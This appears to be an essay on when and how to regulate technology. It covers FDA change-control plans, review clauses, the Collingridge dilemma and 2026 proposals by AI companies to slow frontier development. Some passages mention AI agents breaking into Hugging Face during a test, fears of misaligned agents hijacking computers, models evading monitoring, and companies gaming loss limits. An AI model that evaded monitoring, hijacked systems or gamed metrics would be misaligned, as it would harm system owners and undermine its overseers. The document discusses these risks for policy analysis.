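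*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the plan for Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting patients who had the disease and for clearing those who didn't. The developers tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups.

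Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and that 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had such a plan. Of those plans, 72 per cent reported all four elements the researchers looked for.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a much higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent). If both counts used the same definitions, only 15 of the other 626 devices in the three-year sample, about 2 per cent, would have had a plan. A peak in 2024 followed by a collapse would be strange, since the FDA published its final guidance that December. The two studies probably counted devices or plans differently, but both found that at least four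 in five devices had no plan.

Uptake may be low because some manufacturers don't expect to change their software and others find it hard to predict which changes they will want, so it doesn't necessarily mean the idea has failed. Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity but say the barriers are still unknown. These counts also don't show how many manufacturers used their plans or whether patients benefited.

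The EU AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk systems. A provider that defines future changes during the first assessment doesn't need a new assessment when it makes them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give.

### What happens if nobody acts

| Arrangement | What triggers a review | Who decides | Evidence | If nobody acts |
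|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality standards | Five-year deadline, often enforced by lawsuit | Head of EPA | Research summary checked by outside scientists | The old standard stays |
| Workplace limits | OSHA's own decision | OSHA, subject to the courts | Risk by substance, feasibility by industry | The old limit stays |
| Montreal Protocol | Expert assessments, then a country's proposal | The parties, by two-thirds if necessary | Reports on science, effects and substitutes | The agreed cuts continue |
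| Section 702 | Expiry date | Congress and the president | Hearings and agency statistics, some of it secret | The law lapses, but existing orders run on |
| FDA change plans | The manufacturer wants to make a listed change | The manufacturer, within approved limits | Tests specified in the plan | The device stays as it was |

The last column matters at least as much as the length of the review period. EPA and OSHA can both leave an old limit in place, and both often have, even though only EPA has a deadline. Under the Montreal Protocol, scheduled cuts go ahead even if the parties can't agree on anything new.

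Legislators could write a similar default for a technical limit, so that the number changes by a set amount each year unless officials decide otherwise. A missed review would then do less damage. This works only if legislators know which way the number should move. It would have suited the computer export limits of the 1990s, which officials repeatedly raised late, but it is much harder to apply to a compute threshold.

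### What repeated reviews cost

The most obvious drawback of scheduled review is the staff time it takes. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets for writing new rules were already stretched and that re-examining old ones was a luxury. OSHA's experience suggests they weren't exaggerating, since it spent years on seven substances without finishing a rule. An agency can limit the work by reviewing only rules where new evidence is likely to matter, as McCray and colleagues also suggest.

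Companies face a different problem, because they have to invest before they can be sure which rule will apply. EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in February 2024. It was supposed to decide within two years which areas met the new limit, but by April 2026 it hadn't, and it was asking a court to strike the limit down. A company planning a factory had to prepare for either outcome. McCray and colleagues speculate that many firms would rather have a poor rule than a changing one. A plan approved in advance reduces this uncertainty, because the manufacturer knows which changes it can make and what tests they have to pass.

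Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress in November 2026 to oppose adding Section 702 to the annual defence bill, while intelligence officials pressed for its return. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters wanted to use the defence bill even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Public-interest groups usually have less money than the industries they oppose, and McCray and colleagues suspect that some would rather keep a flawed rule than fight over it every few years.

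## Models and proposals for when to act and when to slow development

Review clauses and expiry dates help only once a government has a rule. The government also has to decide when to write one, and whether to slow the technology in the meantime. Philosophers and economists have studied the timing of rules for decades. Since September 2026, leading AI companies have been publicly discussing how to slow their own work.

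### Collingridge's argument

The Collingridge dilemma, which comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), rests on roughly four premises:

1. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its harms well enough to justify restricting it.
2. Most of the missing evidence comes from widespread use.
3. As use spreads, people build businesses, habits and other technologies around it.
4. Changing the technology then becomes slow and expensive.

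The dilemma's premises don't quite guarantee that society loses control before it has the evidence to act. If evidence of harm takes two years to appear and dependence takes ten, regulators have eight years in which they know enough and can still act. The dilemma depends on how fast evidence appears relative to dependence, so it can hold for one use of AI and not for another. Regulators probably have such a period for hiring software, but may have none for an open-weight model that is good at hacking.

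Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies easy to change, by favouring decisions whose mistakes people can detect early and correct quickly and cheaply. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He was wary of technologies that come in large, expensive units with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations. A flexible option can be the better choice even if the best forecast slightly favours a rigid one, because the forecast may be wrong.

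For AI, this would favour offering a new model through the company's own servers for a while before publishing its weights, and issuing chip licences that expire instead of setting permanent limits. The remedy does not help when a single mistake is too large to correct.

### What waiting is worth

Economists put a value on keeping options open. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new technology is harmful. If it is, it will do 10 units of damage a year for 15 years, 150 in all. A safety rule would prevent all damage from the day it takes effect, but companies would have to spend 60 units on equipment they can't resell. After a year, everyone will know whether the technology is harmful.

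| Choice | Expected cost if damage builds up year by year | Expected cost if the first year's use causes all 150 units |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule now | 60 | 60 |
| Wait a year, then impose it if needed | 35 | 75 |
| Never impose it | 75 | 75 |

Waiting has an expected cost of only 0.5 × (10 + 60) = 35, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will need the equipment. A government that compares only "now" with "never" will overlook this option and impose the rule at once. But if a single year's use does all the damage, a delayed rule prevents none of it, and acting now is cheapest. In 2000, Robert Pindyck made the general point that unrecoverable compliance costs are a reason to wait, while lasting damage is a reason to act early.

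Waiting is cheaper than acting now when p(d + c) < c, or d < c(1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of harm, c is the compliance cost and d is the damage done before the rule takes effect. In the example, the limit on d is 60 units, but it would be 540 if the probability of harm were only 10 per cent. A small chance of permanent damage can therefore justify an early rule only if the damage would be very large compared with the cost of the rule.

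Slow rulemaking also reduces the benefit of waiting. If officials start drafting only after the first year and take another four years to finish, the average for the US rules that GAO timed, damage builds up for five years. The loss from waiting is then 55 units, only 5 less than from acting now, instead of 25 less. Officials could keep most of the benefit of waiting by drafting the rule during the first year and holding it in reserve.

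### Learning with and without use

The example assumes that a year of waiting brings an answer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a version in which society learns gradually. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that is more productive and improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date, with damage proportional to its productivity, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

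In this model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the potential damage is large enough, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the potential damage grows along with the benefits. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt too early. A uniform tax helps but usually isn't enough, since the risk differs between sectors.

The key assumption is that society learns as time passes, regardless of how much people use the technology. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) changes this assumption. If regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, slowing adoption also slows learning. Faster adoption is then generally better, especially if society can reverse that adoption later.

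Which model fits depends on the harm. Regulators will probably learn about unfair hiring decisions mostly from real cases, as Gans assumes. But testers can find out whether an AI system can break into a network before it is released. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Releasing such a system more slowly therefore sacrifices little knowledge about that harm. Neither model gives a number of months to wait, and both concern the adoption of a technology, not the pace of the research behind it.

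### Whether law is in a race

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects to the idea that law is in a race with technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses argues that new technology matters to law when it lets people do new things, and that this creates four kinds of problem. Society may want a rule for the new conduct. It may be unclear how existing law applies. An existing rule may cover too much or too little. A rule may become obsolete because the facts that justified it have changed.

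Many technical advances cause none of these problems, so doubling a chip's speed doesn't necessarily leave the law twice as far behind. This account fits several cases well, including two from computer law. The 180-day line for email became obsolete when storage became cheap, and the argument over computer access "without authorization" was about how a vague law applied to ordinary office work. Neither failure can be measured by how many years late legislators were.

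The speed of technical progress causes problems for governance when a rule contains a number that technology overtakes, as happened with limits on computer exports. Speed also matters when a danger grows directly with a model's abilities. The companies now proposing to slow down have a different concern, that research making models more capable will outpace research making them controllable.

### Amodei's waiting period

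Earlier proposals tied a slowdown to test results. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) suggested that developers test models for dangerous abilities and pause together when one fails. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to support a slowdown later. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

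Two things had changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up AI research (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

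The September essay called for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. It didn't specify a speed or an end date. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law in November. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The law would also include capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security had not improved to match its capabilities (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

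Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it did so mainly to protect its models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions. Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

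Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait for each new model hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. This overstates the delay, because it assumes that research stops during each wait, whereas Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model. If the newest model made research 20 per cent faster (an invented figure), doing without it for 14 days would delay progress by just over two days. Even a 90-day wait would delay progress by only 15 days.

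The wait would matter much more if models began to build their successors within weeks. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Anthropic's Opus models came about 82 days apart in 2025 and 2026, so its own limit would constrain only a much faster cycle. A waiting period does little to slow the current pace and works best as a guard against runaway acceleration, which is how Amodei presents it.

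### A common limit on loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit which models companies train. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, which pretraining loss measures directly, however much of the research AI does. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on the milestones they must reach before going past it. His one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

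Unlike a 14-day wait, this limit would last until safety research succeeded. That suits its purpose better, but nobody can say in advance how long that would take. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A strict milestone might then keep the limit in place for years. If the milestone were vague, companies eager to continue could declare that they had met it.

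The companies would first have to measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.57. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy.

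A limit on loss would catch efficiency gains in pretraining that a limit on training compute would miss. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training, according to a METR employee's personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase.

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but raises three objections to basing a limit on it. The main one is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

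Companies could also make their loss look worse without making a model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z would have infinite loss on text with a Z in it, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss an unusual choice of training data. Kaplan thinks such gaming would cost companies almost nothing. Davidmanheim agrees it is possible but thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Either way, the limit would need auditors who could inspect a company's data and training methods.

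The last objection is that if only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that nobody intended. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worry that existing base models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into AI researchers better than any human.

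Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period, presumably by helping decide which models it covers. Anthropic has an interest here, because a limit on unadjusted loss per token would constrain it sooner than OpenAI. But the best evidence for Kaplan's main objection comes from OpenAI's models.

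The proposals differ most in what would end each limit:

| Proposal | What it limits | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law: waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60–90 days at first | The date, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's law: capability thresholds | Training or deploying a model | Not fixed | Matching gains in safety and security |
| Anthropic's own wait | Using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | The date |
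| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security |
| Pachocki's common limit | Models past an agreed loss level | Not fixed | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |

### Progress held in reserve

Limits on development tend to create an overhang, which is capability held back but ready to use. Larsen and colleagues explain that the type of limit determines the type of overhang. Under a loss limit, researchers keep finding better training methods and save them for later. If companies move computing power from capability research to safety work, they can move it back. If they delay using finished models, the models accumulate.

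Suppose a limit stops all progress for a year, and progress then runs at double speed until it catches up with its old trend. An ability due six months into the pause arrives nine months late, one due at the end of the pause arrives six months late, and one due a year after that arrives on time. Society gains time at first, but during the second year it has only half as long as usual to adapt to each new step.

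Cotra and Denain measured a sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and the forum user gw suggested that the company was clearing a backlog. If so, the release of a deliberate overhang could be just as sudden.

An overhang also makes theft more damaging. Someone who stole a year's worth of unused methods could apply them at once, and Stein-Perlman expects this would probably end the slowdown. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods. This restriction would be harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, because a company can test many ideas in small experiments.

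They still support the loss limit as it stands, although they prefer other ways of slowing down. An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevents. Relaxing the limit gradually would also release the stored progress in smaller steps. In the invented example, spreading the catch-up over two years would make progress one and a half times as fast as usual instead of twice as fast.

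### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year slowdown would lead to a great many deaths.

Amodei replies that moving too fast could forfeit the benefits altogether. As a rough calculation, if a catastrophe would wipe out fifty years' worth of benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. If the loss would be permanent, a much smaller reduction is enough. But a delay that produces no useful safety research has only drawbacks, so opponents can accept the danger and still doubt that anyone would use the time well.

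Opponents also argue that rivals won't slow down. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and puts their lead over China at no more than six to twelve months most of the time. A company that pauses for longer than its lead falls behind a competitor that may be less careful. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

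Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls. This is a good argument for waits of weeks, but a less convincing one for a limit that might last a year, because the best Chinese open-weight models are already only months behind. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. But if a rival took its place, the world would benefit only from any difference in their speeds and any example the company had set.

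Slowing development may benefit the companies that propose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. Leading companies that agree on a common pace may also protect one another from competition. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

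A limit on the most capable models, though, restrains the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The testing and audits probably pose a greater risk of entrenching the leaders, because a rich company can afford them more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier.

Karpf mostly objects to letting the industry police itself, and he favours regulation. A law would answer much of his objection, but a major US rule can take years, and Amodei thinks AI may be able to build its own successors in the near future. Until a law exists, each company can drop its voluntary limit when a competitor pulls ahead.
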